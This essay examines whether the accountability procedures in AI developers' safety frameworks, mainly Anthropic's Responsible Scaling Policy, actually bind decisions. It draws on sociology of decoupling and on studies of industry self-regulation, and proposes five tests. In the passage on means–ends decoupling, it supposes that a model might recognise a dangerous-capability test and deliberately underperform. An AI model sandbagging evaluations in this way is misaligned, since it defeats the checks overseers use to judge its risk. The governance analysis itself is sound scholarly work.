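# Accountability procedures in AI developers' safety frameworks: do they bind decisions?

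## Safety frameworks and the procedures written into them

A safety framework is a policy in which a developer of advanced AI sets out how it will assess and manage catastrophic risk from its most capable models. Leading developers began publishing these policies in 2023, before any law required them to. A typical framework describes the capability levels at which a model would become dangerous, commits the company to test for them, and specifies stronger safeguards, or at least further steps, for each one. Later versions also contain rules on who signs off on decisions, what they must write down, whom they must tell, how staff can report a breach, and who checks afterwards that the rules were followed.

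Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. It was the first company to publish such a policy, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Anthropic has since revised the policy eight times.

Anthropic has changed its definition of catastrophic harm. In version 1.0, Anthropic (2023) defined it as thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that a model directly caused and that would not have happened without it. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives no figures and uses the term for the most severe harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". The company addresses the numerical definitions in statutes in separate compliance documents.

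### Why developers wrote them

In 2023, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and ARC Evals, a group that tests models for dangerous abilities and has since become METR, were developing the general idea of a responsible scaling policy. Anthropic credits them in version 1.0 of its own policy. Britain, the EU and the United States were drafting their own proposals, and in July Anthropic and other companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on security and testing. The British government was also urging developers towards what it called responsible capability scaling. In its reply, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic wrote that it would like to see every frontier developer adopt such a policy.

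In 2023, nobody could specify the safeguards that a model several generations ahead would need, and Anthropic did not think the models then on sale posed much risk of catastrophe. A conditional promise let the company carry on while stating in advance when it would have to do more. When it announced the policy, Anthropic compared it to the testing that car and aircraft makers do before a product reaches the market.

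Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), published a year after the first version, gives a fuller account of the document's purposes. Anthropic wanted it to be an internal operating procedure, a public statement of its plans, and a prototype that other developers and perhaps regulators could borrow from. The first two purposes are hard to combine because an operating procedure has to guide the people who work under it, which a public statement of plans does not have to do. Much of the difficulty in judging a safety framework comes from its being both.

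### Thresholds and safety levels

A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards or further steps. For example, a model crosses the threshold Anthropic set in 2024 for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. The baseline is what the same people could do with the online resources of 2023, funding and up to a year. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework has four thresholds. One covers known chemical and biological weapons, and another covers novel ones. The third covers AI systems with enough access and autonomy to sabotage high-stakes work, and the fourth covers the automation of research, especially AI research.

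Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) are a graded set of safeguards, modelled loosely on the biosafety levels that the US government uses for laboratories handling dangerous pathogens. In version 1.0, each level had containment measures, which Anthropic needed in order to train or keep a model, and deployment measures, which it needed before anyone used the model. ASL-1 required no measures and covered systems that clearly pose no catastrophic risk, such as a program that only plays chess. ASL-2 covered the Claude models of the day. ASL-3 required security that made it unlikely that anyone short of a state could steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and defences that expert testers could not get round. Anthropic had not yet defined ASL-4 but promised to do so before training its first ASL-3 model.

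At that stage, the thresholds determined the required safeguards almost automatically. Anthropic committed to testing a model each time its effective compute grew fourfold, and also every three months. (Effective compute is roughly the computing power the same training would have needed without any improvement in methods.) The tests had to give early warning, with a safety margin equivalent to a sixfold increase in effective compute. For autonomous abilities, the company listed five sample tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours. A model passed a task by succeeding once in ten attempts, and passing half of the tasks triggered the warning. If the safeguards for the next level were not ready, Anthropic had to pause training and analyse the risk.

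Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy replaced the preset tests with a requirement to make an affirmative case that a model fell well short of each threshold. If Anthropic could not make the case, it would act as though the model had crossed the threshold. Its reason for the change was that its most accurate tests changed too often for the Board to approve them in advance. That is plausible, and a fixed test can miss a danger that nobody thought of when writing it. But the change also made the outcome depend on a judgement, and therefore on who makes it and who can object.

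The meaning of ASL also narrowed in October 2024. People had used the term for both models and safeguards, but it now refers only to safeguards. In version 3.4, Anthropic uses it for the protections currently in place, because it found a specific list of controls for future models "overly rigid".

### Substantive and procedural commitments

Anthropic separated two kinds of promise in the first version of the policy, published in 2023. A substantive commitment is a promise about an outcome or a safeguard. The best-known example, printed in bold, is Anthropic's promise to pause scaling or delay the release of new models whenever its ability to scale exceeded its ability to comply with the safety procedures for the relevant level. A procedural commitment is a promise about how the company makes, records, reports or reviews a decision. For example, Anthropic promised that a designated member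 of staff would report to its governing bodies every quarter on how far it had implemented the policy and on any deficiencies.

A company can keep its procedural commitments while breaking its substantive ones, or the reverse. It might file every report on time for a model it should have held back, or skip a form for a harmless model. The two kinds of commitment are not always easy to separate. For example, Anthropic's 2023 list of procedural commitments included a promise to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, which has more to do with money than with process.

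In February 2026, version 3 of Anthropic's framework shifted the balance from substantive promises towards procedures. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do whatever other companies do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It has dropped its general promise to pause. It still promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, and to delay development in some narrow cases, for instance if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

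### Who takes part in the decisions

Four parties have recurring roles in Anthropic's procedures. The Board of Directors approves every change to the RSP and receives the reports on which the company's main decisions are based. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body separate from the shareholders, elects directors, and the Board consults it before changing the RSP. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) decide together whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether the plans that depend on it go ahead. The RSO, a member of staff, is also responsible for implementing the policy, receives reports of noncompliance and settles questions of interpretation.

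The Trust is separate from Anthropic's shareholders, who have recently become more numerous. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

### What each version changed

The dates below come from the list of versions that Anthropic (2026) keeps on its website and the change log at the end of version 3.4. The log does not itemise the changes made in the February 2026 rewrite. Most of the differences between the 2025 and July 2026 texts must date from that rewrite, because the later entries account for only a few of them.

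| Version and effective date | Procedures added | Procedures changed or removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 19 September 2023 | RSO, with quarterly reports to Board and LTBT; evaluation results to both; Board approval of amendments after consulting the LTBT; anonymous noncompliance reporting, due by ASL-3; tests of internal safety procedures; financial planning for a pause | First version |
| 2.0, 15 October 2024 | Capability and Safeguards Reports, with CEO and RSO deciding; internal and outside expert feedback; protection of reporters from retaliation; limits on non-disparagement clauses; notice to the US government when a model needs more than ASL-2; third-party procedural review about once a year | Regular full assessments every six months instead of three; no advance Board approval of evaluations; quarterly implementation report and financial planning for a pause removed |
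| 2.1, 31 March 2025 | Review of all thresholds at each upgrade of safeguards | Promise to define the next level's evaluations in advance removed |
| 2.2, 14 May 2025 | None | None (narrower ASL-3 security standard) |
| 3.0, 24 February 2026 | Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals; outside review of certain Risk Reports; Board and LTBT approval where a report leans heavily on comparison with other developers; a second recipient for noncompliance reports | Risk Reports every three to six months replace Capability and Safeguards Reports; notice to Board and LTBT follows approval of a report, where it used to precede deployment; US government notice, incident exercises and yearly reapproval of safeguards removed |
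| 3.1, 2 April 2026 | None | Clarified use of internal feedback on Risk Reports |
| 3.2, 29 April 2026 | LTBT can request outside review, approves the reviewers and receives regular briefings | None |
| 3.3, 26 May 2026 | None | Revised rules for analysing single models between Risk Reports |
| 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Public disclosure of every redaction | Fully unredacted Risk Reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff; reports describe a date up to 30 days before publication; several outside reviewers may divide a report |

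The officer, the Board's say over amendments and the promise of an anonymous reporting channel all date from the first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in September 2023. Version 2.0 added the written reports, named the people who decide on them, and promised an outside check. It also replaced the officer's quarterly account of implementation, which had gone to both the Board and the Trust, with regular updates to the Board about noncompliance, with no mention of the Trust. The governance chapter stayed essentially the same in version 2.1 and next changed substantially in version 3.0.

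Five of the nine versions took effect between late February and early July 2026, and their changes to accountability procedures were mixed. In April the Trust gained the power to call for an outside review. In July Anthropic reduced the group of employees entitled to an unredacted Risk Report, though all regular-clearance staff still receive one with minimal redactions. A procedure removed from the RSP is no longer a public commitment, but it may continue elsewhere in the company, since Anthropic now handles some legal requirements in separate documents.

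Other developers have also revised their frameworks. OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and replaced it with a second version in April 2025. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and issued new versions in February and September 2025. Both companies tie safeguards to described levels of ability, much as Anthropic does, but neither uses AI Safety Levels. OpenAI sorts dangerous abilities into "High" and "Critical", and Google DeepMind uses Critical Capability Levels.

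### Do the procedures bind decisions?

A procedure is binding here if it changes a decision on training, deployment or safeguards, or would change one in foreseeable circumstances. Its presence in a published policy does not settle this. Anthropic (2026), announcing version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), presented the new measures as a way to increase "the transparency and accountability of our decision-making". GovAI values the Risk Reports and the Roadmap for their transparency, but notes that they still depend largely on what the company reports about itself. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post from the day of the release, is more candid about the limits. The post, written in a personal capacity but referring to Anthropic as "we", points out that the company could always revise the RSP, even though readers easily got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves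 to the mast".

Decisions can also change for reasons unrelated to a procedure. On 30 November 2026 Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed the pre-training of its next model from November to January at the earliest, in order to improve its security. He did not attribute the delay to any incident and said that the company "undertook it proactively", The Straits Times reported. The delay by itself is not evidence that the RSP's procedures produced it. A release that goes ahead on schedule does not show that they failed either, because a careful review may have found nothing wrong. The question is whether a model is handled differently because the officer signs a report, the Board reads it or an employee reports a breach.

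## Ceremonial compliance and decoupling

Since the 1970s, sociologists have studied organisations that adopt procedures but carry on working as before. Decoupling is their term for a gap between an organisation's formal policy and its practice, or between its practice and the goal behind it. Ceremonial compliance means adopting a formal procedure mainly to appear legitimate, with little effect on the work. Neither term implies lying, and the people who run a ceremonial procedure often believe in it.

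### Why organisations adopt procedures they barely use

Meyer and Rowan (1977) set out the original theory in *Institutionalized Organizations*. Earlier scholars, drawing on Max Weber, had mostly assumed that large organisations have departments, job titles and written rules because these help coordinate complicated work. But field researchers kept finding that staff broke the rules, decisions were not carried out, and inspections were too vague to coordinate anything. If formal structure did not coordinate the work, its prevalence needed another explanation.

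Meyer and Rowan argue that a society develops shared ideas about how a proper organisation deals with a given problem, and that law, professional training, public opinion and the courts' notions of negligence reinforce these ideas. They call the ideas myths because people take them for granted whether or not anyone has checked that they work. Organisations that adopt the approved elements look responsible and so find it easier to attract money, staff and support, while those that leave them out look negligent. One of the article's examples is the No Smoking sign, which a firm needs to avoid a charge of negligence even if nobody enforces it.

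The approved procedures are hard to apply because they are general, while the cases staff handle are particular. They also cost money without improving the product, and different parts of society want incompatible things. An organisation could resist the procedures, conform rigidly and cut itself off from outsiders, admit that the procedures do not fit the work, or promise reform. Meyer and Rowan think each option has a drawback. Promising reform, for example, concedes that the present arrangements are inadequate.

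The more stable solution is to keep the procedures but separate them from the actual work. Managers delegate to professionals and do not supervise them closely. They keep goals vague and stop collecting data on results. "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients", as the article puts it, and schools play down measures of achievement. Such an organisation relies on a "logic of confidence and good faith", in which everyone assumes that everyone else is doing their job. Inspections could undermine this assumption by uncovering problems, so organisations minimise them or make them ceremonial. Accrediting agencies, trustees and government departments often help by accepting credentials and categories at face value, because that is more predictable than checking.

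Meyer and Rowan describe a continuum of organisations, not all of which behave like this. At one end are producers with routine methods and output that buyers can easily judge, which have to keep rules and work aligned or lose business. At the other end are organisations with uncertain methods and output that is hard to appraise, such as schools, government bureaucracies and research and development units. An organisation can also move along the continuum. On their account, American schools went from giving specific training under strict tests to providing loosely defined services that outsiders judge by certificates.

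An AI developer is at both ends of this continuum. Customers quickly find out whether a coding assistant writes code that works. Nobody can find out in the same way whether the company's safety procedures have made a catastrophe less likely, because we would expect a year without one whether the safeguards were good or the models were harmless. By Meyer and Rowan's reasoning, a company that manages its products tightly could therefore still manage its safety procedures loosely.

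The 1977 article presents a theory with illustrations but no data of its own, and ends with a list of studies for others to carry out. It takes no position on whether decoupling is bad overall. According to the article, staff committed to the organisation often make things work informally, and the confidence that ceremony produces is "in no way fraudulent". A safety team might likewise do careful work that the official procedure neither requires nor records.

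### Policy, practice and purpose

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, reviewed the research that followed and concluded that it had concentrated on the less important gap, the one between having a policy and carrying it out. They argued that outside pressure for accountability and transparency was pushing organisations to align their practice with their policies, and that this had made a different gap more common. In this second gap, which they call means–ends decoupling, the organisation does what its policy requires, but its activity has no clear connection to the goal.

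Suppose a developer has promised, as Anthropic did in 2023, to test its models for dangerous abilities every time effective compute grows fourfold. It then trains a model past that point and releases it without running the tests. Its practice does not match its policy, and anyone with access to the training records and test logs could establish this by comparing dates.

A developer can comply fully with its policy and still not know whether its model is dangerous. Suppose it runs every test on time, records the results honestly and finds that the model scores below the threshold. The tests for biological weapons may have consisted of written questions, although most people are unable to make such a weapon because they lack laboratory skill. Or the model may have recognised the test and deliberately underperformed. Comparing dates would not reveal either problem. Only somebody who understands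 the tests, the model and the threat could find it, and experts might well disagree.

When an organisation tries to monitor work whose connection to its goal is unclear, Bromley and Powell expect it to develop a more complicated internal structure, reform itself perpetually, and often divert resources from its core goals. Anthropic's RSP, with nine versions in under three years and periodic Risk Reports, partly fits this description. Staff who write and review these reports have less time to build safeguards. But a company honestly learning how to test a new technology would also revise its policy often and write a great deal down, so the pattern is weak evidence of decoupling.

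Narrowing one of the two gaps can widen the other. A rule that prescribes the same test for every model is easy to check and leaves little room for a gap between policy and practice, but if the test is poor, the rule commits the company to measuring the wrong thing. Giving staff discretion lets them replace a test that has stopped being informative, but makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether the company followed its policy. Anthropic made this tradeoff when it gave up its preset tests in October 2024.

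Organisations can also adopt the same procedure for different reasons. In *Decoupling Revisited*, Bromley, Hwang and Powell analysed interviews with the executive directors of 200 randomly sampled American nonprofits about strategic planning, a practice that charities had borrowed from business. The directors' reasons for adopting it were associational, managerial or opportunistic, and in some organisations the adoption was only symbolic. Two AI developers with almost identical frameworks could likewise use them quite differently, so comparing the frameworks reveals little about either company's practice.

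A company can also do the reverse, keeping a practice but dropping the policy behind it. This lowers outsiders' expectations and leaves the company free to stop later. If Anthropic continues a procedure it has removed from the RSP, an employee who wants to insist on it no longer has a public text to cite.

### Vague laws, easy imitation and auditing

The sociologist of law Lauren Edelman studied how such procedures arise in response to law. *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance* (Edelman 1990) examined the personnel practices of 52 American organisations using event-history analysis, which estimates what makes an event more likely at a given time. She found that the civil rights mandates of the 1960s had made arbitrary management look illegitimate. Employers extended due process to their staff, for instance by setting up formal grievance procedures, and went well beyond what the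 statutes required.

Her 1992 article, *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures*, explains how the law had this effect. According to *Organizations and Law*, a guide to her work by the podcast Talking About Organizations, the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibited discrimination without clearly defining it, so employers had to work out for themselves what compliance meant. Edelman argued that employers respond to such laws by creating visible symbols of compliance, such as an equal opportunity office or a written anti-discrimination rule. She thought this most likely where the law is ambiguous, regulates procedures more than results, and is weakly enforced. In later work she added that judges begin to treat these structures as evidence of compliance, so employers help to write the standard by which courts judge them.

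AI developers wrote their frameworks before any statute required them, so Edelman's sequence starts at a different point, but its last step still applies. If a law requires developers to publish and follow a framework, the developers decide much of what compliance involves.

The legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec is more suspicious of internal compliance programmes. American law in several fields reduces or removes a company's liability if it can show that its programme was "effective". Krawiec's *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003) found little evidence that such programmes reduce misconduct and growing evidence that they do not. The signs of a good programme are easy to copy, and courts and regulators struggle to tell whether one works, particularly after the event. A company can therefore reduce its liability and look respectable to customers while continuing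 profitable illegal conduct. Krawiec suggests that companies might settle for ineffective programmes because penalties are too low or detection too patchy to make compliance profitable, or because managers gain from the misconduct while others bear most of the losses.

Krawiec also points out that because the law treats firms without a programme harshly, even an honest, well-run firm has to pay for structures it may not need. She says that most managers are no doubt sincerely committed to obeying the law, but she objects to a legal test that cannot distinguish them from the rest.

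*Purpose Driven Compliance* (2026) describes today's compliance programmes as "enforcement-driven". Large organisations have almost uniformly built them in areas where enforcement has been significant, such as bribery, money laundering, antitrust, privacy and cybersecurity. These programmes assume that perfect compliance is impossible and expressly tolerate a certain amount of misconduct. That may be sensible for expense claims, but it is harder to defend for a procedure meant to stop a model from helping someone make a biological weapon, where a single failure could cause the harm the procedure is meant to prevent. The AI frameworks also differ from these programmes in that companies published them when there was nothing to enforce. Fear of penalties therefore cannot explain them, and reputation, belief or a wish to shape future rules must have played a part.

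Michael Power, a professor of accounting, applied the same suspicion to auditing in *The Audit Society* (1997), which describes how the practice spread in Britain from company accounts into hospitals, universities and much of the public sector. Auditors cannot recheck every transaction, so they mostly examine the organisation's own controls, and organisations respond by building systems that are easy to audit. The audit then gives its audience the reassurance they wanted, but it may reveal little about the quality of the underlying work. When an audit fails to catch a scandal, the usual response is to demand more auditing. Power also saw a danger opposite to decoupling, in which the demands of the audit can change the work itself, so that professionals start to do what is easy to document.

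These writers disagree about intent and about what would help. Meyer and Rowan argue that decoupling need not be planned, because it is how a well-meaning organisation copes with demands that do not fit its work. Krawiec is concerned with an incentive that a dishonest firm can exploit on purpose, and the obvious response is for courts to give less credit for having a compliance programme. Edelman emphasises who gets to interpret a vague rule, which suggests writing clearer rules about results. Krawiec's main worry is that outsiders lack information, so a reader persuaded by her might welcome an outside reviewer of an AI company's Risk Report. A reader persuaded by Power would want to know whether the reviewer reran any tests or only read the company's description of them.

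### How often the gap appears

Share buybacks are one of the clearest examples of companies announcing policies and not carrying them out. A company that announces a buyback programme tells investors that it will spend spare cash on its own shares, which leaves managers with less to waste. In *Decoupling Policy from Practice* (2001), James Westphal and Edward Zajac compared the programmes that large American corporations adopted with what they went on to do, over six years in which investors were pressing for such measures. Companies were more likely to leave a programme unexecuted if their top executives had more power over the board. They were also more likely to do so if they had done it before or had ties to other companies that had, which suggests that decoupling is partly learned.

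A company that announces a buyback has not promised to complete it, and may have a good reason to stop, such as a sudden need for cash. But that would not explain why executives' power over the board should matter. An earlier study by the same pair (1994) followed 570 of the largest American corporations over two decades. A substantial number adopted long-term incentive plans for their chief executives and then made little or no use of them. This, too, was more common where the chief executive was powerful.

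The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is closer to the AI case because it consisted of voluntary safety commitments by companies whose accidents could harm the public. The American industry association launched it in the late 1980s, after the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people. Members had to sign up to codes of good practice, but in its first decade the programme did not require outside verification or set explicit sanctions for members who ignored the codes.

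In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, with non-members. They used data from 1987 to 1996 from the US Toxics Release Inventory, to which plants have to report their emissions of listed chemicals. Members did not improve faster than other chemical companies after the programme began, and on some measures they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because companies can benefit from the reputation without doing the work.

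One objection is that companies chose whether to join, and those with the worst pollution problems may have had the most reason to. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) tried to correct for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* They studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001, and used the regulatory pressure on a firm's plants to predict whether the firm would join. Plants belonging to participating firms emitted about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants outside the programme. Average pollution in the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the gap equals several years of progress. The estimate is valid only if regulatory pressure affects pollution solely through membership, which is debatable. Still, two studies with different methods failed to find the improvement that the programme was meant to produce.

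Self-regulation sometimes works. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2010) studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had committed to police themselves under a federal policy that reduces penalties for companies that find and report their own violations. These facilities were more likely to follow through where regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were also more likely to do so if they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a poor record of compliance were much less likely to follow through.

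Close observation helped, but an explicit threat at the moment of commitment hurt, perhaps because people who volunteer feel more obliged than people who give in. These findings do not favour either side of the usual argument about regulation. AI developers adopted their frameworks voluntarily, without such a threat, but nobody outside could watch them closely. They also had no long record of compliance, good or bad.

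These studies show that decoupling happens and suggest when to expect it, but they do not provide a base rate that we could apply to an AI company. Researchers tend to pick cases in which they already suspect decoupling, and programmes that work attract fewer papers.

A gap between policy and practice can arise without any intent to deceive. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) draws on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational corporations. It found that firms under identical pressures decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. When outsiders could not see what a firm was doing, managers tended to decouple intentionally, in line with what they saw as their interests. When outsiders wanted conflicting things, the gap emerged because managers disagreed about what was being asked of the firm. AI developers face both situations, since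 outsiders see little of their internal testing, and governments, customers, investors and safety researchers want different things from them.

### How ceremony becomes real

The strongest counterargument is that procedures adopted for show can later come to guide decisions. A company that sets up a ceremonial office has to hire somebody to run it, and that person may take the job seriously. András Tilcsik's *From Ritual to Reality* (2010) describes a long-term study of a government agency in a post-communist country. Tilcsik argues that decoupling can undermine itself through the hiring it requires. The agency had adopted a formal, rational system for allocating money, but its officials kept allocating it by their own judgement. To keep up the appearance of using the system, the agency needed people with the right technical training. These newcomers believed in the system, and as they grew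 in number and influence, the agency began to use it.

An AI developer that wants a credible safety framework has to recruit people who can assess biological risk or test a model for signs of deception, and many of them join because they worry about those risks. If the company then ignored its framework, these employees would notice and be angry. They could resign, complain internally or talk to the press, and they could quote the published policy.

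Outsiders can apply the same pressure. Patrick Haack, Dennis Schoeneborn and Christopher Wickert (2012), in *Talking the Talk, Moral Entrapment, Creeping Commitment?*, studied the Equator Principles, a voluntary standard that banks use to manage the social and environmental risks of big projects. They argued that banks that had adopted the standard largely for show could become trapped by their public commitment. Critics took it literally, the banks had to answer in the same terms, and their practice gradually moved closer to what they had said. On this view, even an insincere commitment is useful, because it gives critics something to hold the company to.

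Recoupling can be disruptive. In *The Myth Incarnate*, Tim Hallett (2010) reports on two years of fieldwork in an urban elementary school in the United States. The school had long professed accountability while teachers ran their classrooms more or less as they liked. A new principal then enforced it by tying classroom practice to the official rules. Teachers lost routines they had relied on, called the result "turmoil", and fought the changes. Hallett shows that an empty rule can become a real one when somebody with authority insists on it, and that the people affected may resist even if they had never objected to the rule on paper.

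We should therefore expect friction if a safety procedure begins to bind. Researchers used to quick approvals would have to wait for a report, and a product team would miss a deadline. A procedure that has never inconvenienced anybody may be well designed or may not yet have faced a hard case, but it may also have no effect on decisions.

How far these cases apply to AI developers depends on whether the text stays the same. The banks could not rewrite the Equator Principles on their own, and the school's principal was enforcing a demand from higher authorities. Anthropic writes the RSP and can amend it with the approval of its own Board. Critics can hold the company to a commitment only while it remains in the text, although amendments are public and invite criticism.

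### What the theory predicts for an AI developer

If the frameworks are mainly ceremonial, we would expect companies to write similar documents and borrow vocabulary from fields that the public already trusts. The three main frameworks do share a basic design, and Anthropic's borrows terms from biosafety. The theory also predicts growing complexity, frequent revision and increasingly vague goals. Version 3.4 of the RSP no longer puts a figure on catastrophic harm, which is at least consistent with the last of these predictions.

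Sincere companies would probably do most of these things too. Biosafety is a reasonable model for handling dangerous things, and a fixed number of deaths may be a poor definition of catastrophe. Two other predictions better distinguish ceremonial frameworks from sincere ones. If a framework is ceremonial, we would expect the company to avoid inspections that could embarrass it, and to go ahead with a release whenever a procedure conflicts with the release date. Anthropic's record on the first is mixed. It disclosed its own breaches in October 2024 and has invited outside reviewers, which Meyer and Rowan's theory would not predict, but it also has considerable influence over what the reviewers see. Evidence on the second is scarce because such conflicts happen inside the company.

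The analogy with schools and chemical plants is weak in several ways. Meyer and Rowan wrote about fields with hundreds or thousands of organisations, where everyone had come to take the rules for granted. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, and in 2023 they had no accepted template to copy. Statistical comparisons like the one between chemical companies are impossible with so few cases, and a single chief executive or safety lead can make more difference than any general tendency. However, Meyer and Rowan also noted that powerful organisations try to make their own procedures into rules for all of society, which fairly describes a company that hopes regulators will adopt its policy.

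The founders' beliefs are another difference. The managers in Krawiec's worst case want to get away with something, whereas Anthropic's leaders say that catastrophic risk from AI is real and that the company exists to reduce it. People who think their product might kill everyone, including themselves, have a motive to make the safeguards work that a polluter lacks. This motive matters, but less than it seems to, because Meyer and Rowan's theory does not depend on cynicism. In their account, good faith is what allows people to stop checking on each other, and colleagues who share a mission may find it especially awkward to inspect one another's work. A founder who believes that the world is safer with his company at the frontier also has a sincere reason to resolve doubtful cases in favour of going ahead.

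The most important difference between AI safety frameworks and Responsible Care is that nobody can yet measure the frameworks' thresholds well. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care because plants had to report their emissions, which researchers could compare with the promises. No comparable inventory exists for catastrophic risk. If an AI company completed every test on time but tested the wrong thing, the kind of failure Bromley and Powell describe, its own staff might not know. Gaps between policy and practice are easier to investigate because reports are dated and signed, and a model was either held back or released.

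## How to tell whether a procedure binds

A procedure binds a decision if, in some foreseeable situation, the company would train, release or protect a model differently with the procedure than without it, all else being equal. Small changes count, so a procedure that delays a launch by a week or adds a filter to the model's answers binds the decision to that extent. Changes for the worse also count, such as when a team stops running a worrying test because it would have to report the result.

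Besides binding decisions, a procedure can inform, advise, record or legitimate, and some procedures do only these. A procedure informs if it gives somebody facts, as a monthly email to the directors does. It advises if it gives the decision-maker an opinion they are free to ignore. It records if it leaves an account of what the company decided and why, and it legitimates if it makes staff or outsiders more willing to accept the decision. Each of these can lead to binding. A director who reads an alarming email may object, but the email binds only if the objection, or the fear of one, changes the decision. By this definition, even advice binds if the chief executive reliably follows it, although it would stop binding under a successor who did not.

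Anthropic describes the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap as "public goals against which we will openly grade our progress" and says they are not hard commitments. Publishing the goals informs the public, but they bind Anthropic only if the prospect of a bad grade makes it do something it would otherwise have put off.

### Five tests

Nobody can observe what a company would have decided without a given rule, so the five tests look for features that would make the rule likely to change decisions, and for the evidence such changes would leave.

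1. The veto test: can someone other than the person who wants a "yes" say "no"?
2. The trigger test: does a finding trigger a stated consequence?
3. The exposure test: who learns of a breach, and what does it cost?
4. The amendment test: can the company change the rule before it bites, and who can do so?
5. The record test: is there a recorded decision that came out differently because of the procedure?

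In a hypothetical case, a developer's framework requires it to evaluate each new model for its ability to help make biological weapons. The chief executive and a safety officer must both sign a report on the results. The company has announced that it will launch its next model on 1 June. On 22 May, the outside laboratory running the evaluation says it needs three more weeks. The head of product wants to launch anyway, because the previous model was harmless and a competitor is about to release a model.

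On paper, the safety officer can veto the launch by refusing to sign. Whether her refusal would hold depends on who can dismiss her, what happens if the two signatories disagree, and whether she hears about the delay on 22 May or the night before the launch. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) directs prosecutors to similar factors when they decide whether a company under investigation had a working compliance programme or only a "paper program". These include the compliance staff's seniority, resources, access to the board and any other jobs they hold. A safety officer who also runs the team that built the model has an interest in approving its launch.

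Published frameworks often give management the final decision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's statement that "Leadership is responsible for all final decisions, including accepting residual risks." A rule that relies on the chief executive's caution does not pass the veto test, even if the chief executive is the most cautious person in the company.

Many frameworks rest on what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls if-then commitments, which set out specific responses for when a model reaches a predefined capability threshold. For such a commitment to bind, both the threshold and the response need to be definite. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, most developers' pause commitments use discretionary phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate".

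In the invented case, there is no finding yet. If the framework requires extra safeguards only when the evaluation shows a dangerous ability, the company can launch on 1 June without breaking that rule. If the framework forbids release until the results are in, the company has to delay the launch when the evaluation is late. Developers can easily forget to include a rule for missing results.

A severe consequence can also backfire. GovAI reports Anthropic's argument that its old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because that would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) summarises a similar argument by the governance researcher Jonas Schuett, that pausing is so expensive that developers have strong incentives to comply superficially and therefore need internal auditors.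 A harsher consequence makes a rule stronger only if the people it would hurt do not also decide whether the rule has been triggered. The outside laboratory helps here, unless the company can declare the laboratory's preliminary results good enough.

The laboratory, the evaluation team and both signatories will know if the company launches without the results. The public will know only if the company publishes the dates or somebody talks. Suppose that launching on time is worth $30 million and that the company would lose $50 million in contracts if the public found out. A company that cared only about money would break the rule unless it thought the chance of public discovery was above 60%. Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, who studied compliance with treaties, argued that a high probability of discovery deters violations even without sanctions, because it reduces what the violator can expect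 to gain.

The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study which found that AI companies had kept their earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently. They did best on measures for tracing where content came from, such as watermarking, and worst on securing model weights. Outsiders can look for a watermark more easily than they can inspect a company's security, so this pattern fits the exposure test, though watermarking may also be cheaper. The consequences of a breach also depend on what the company has breached. GovAI thought that deploying a model without adequate safeguards while the pause commitment stood would have drawn scrutiny from the public and possibly from regulators. Filing a form late would probably draw neither.

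A procedure is less binding if the company can easily amend it. Suppose a company has ten days to change "before release" in one of its rules to "within 30 days of release". If the chief executive can do this alone in an afternoon, the rule lasts only as long as he wants it to. If the directors have to approve the change and publish their reasons, changing the rule is slower and more embarrassing. *The Dilemma of Government Responsiveness* (1988) identifies the same weakness in governments' threats and promises, which are less credible because of governments' "capacity to shift direction as new pressures arise".

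A central complaint in the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* was that Anthropic could change its own commitments. One participant maintained that the old text had been very clear about when Anthropic would pause, and that whether the text could be changed was a separate matter. Another replied that Anthropic had never committed to pausing if it could change the commitment at any time: "That's not how commitments work." Both points are fair, because clear conditions help a rule pass the trigger test but not the amendment test. A rule that nobody can change is also a problem, since it may keep a useless evaluation in place. The most important question is whether the company can amend the rule quickly and quietly to suit a decision it is already considering.

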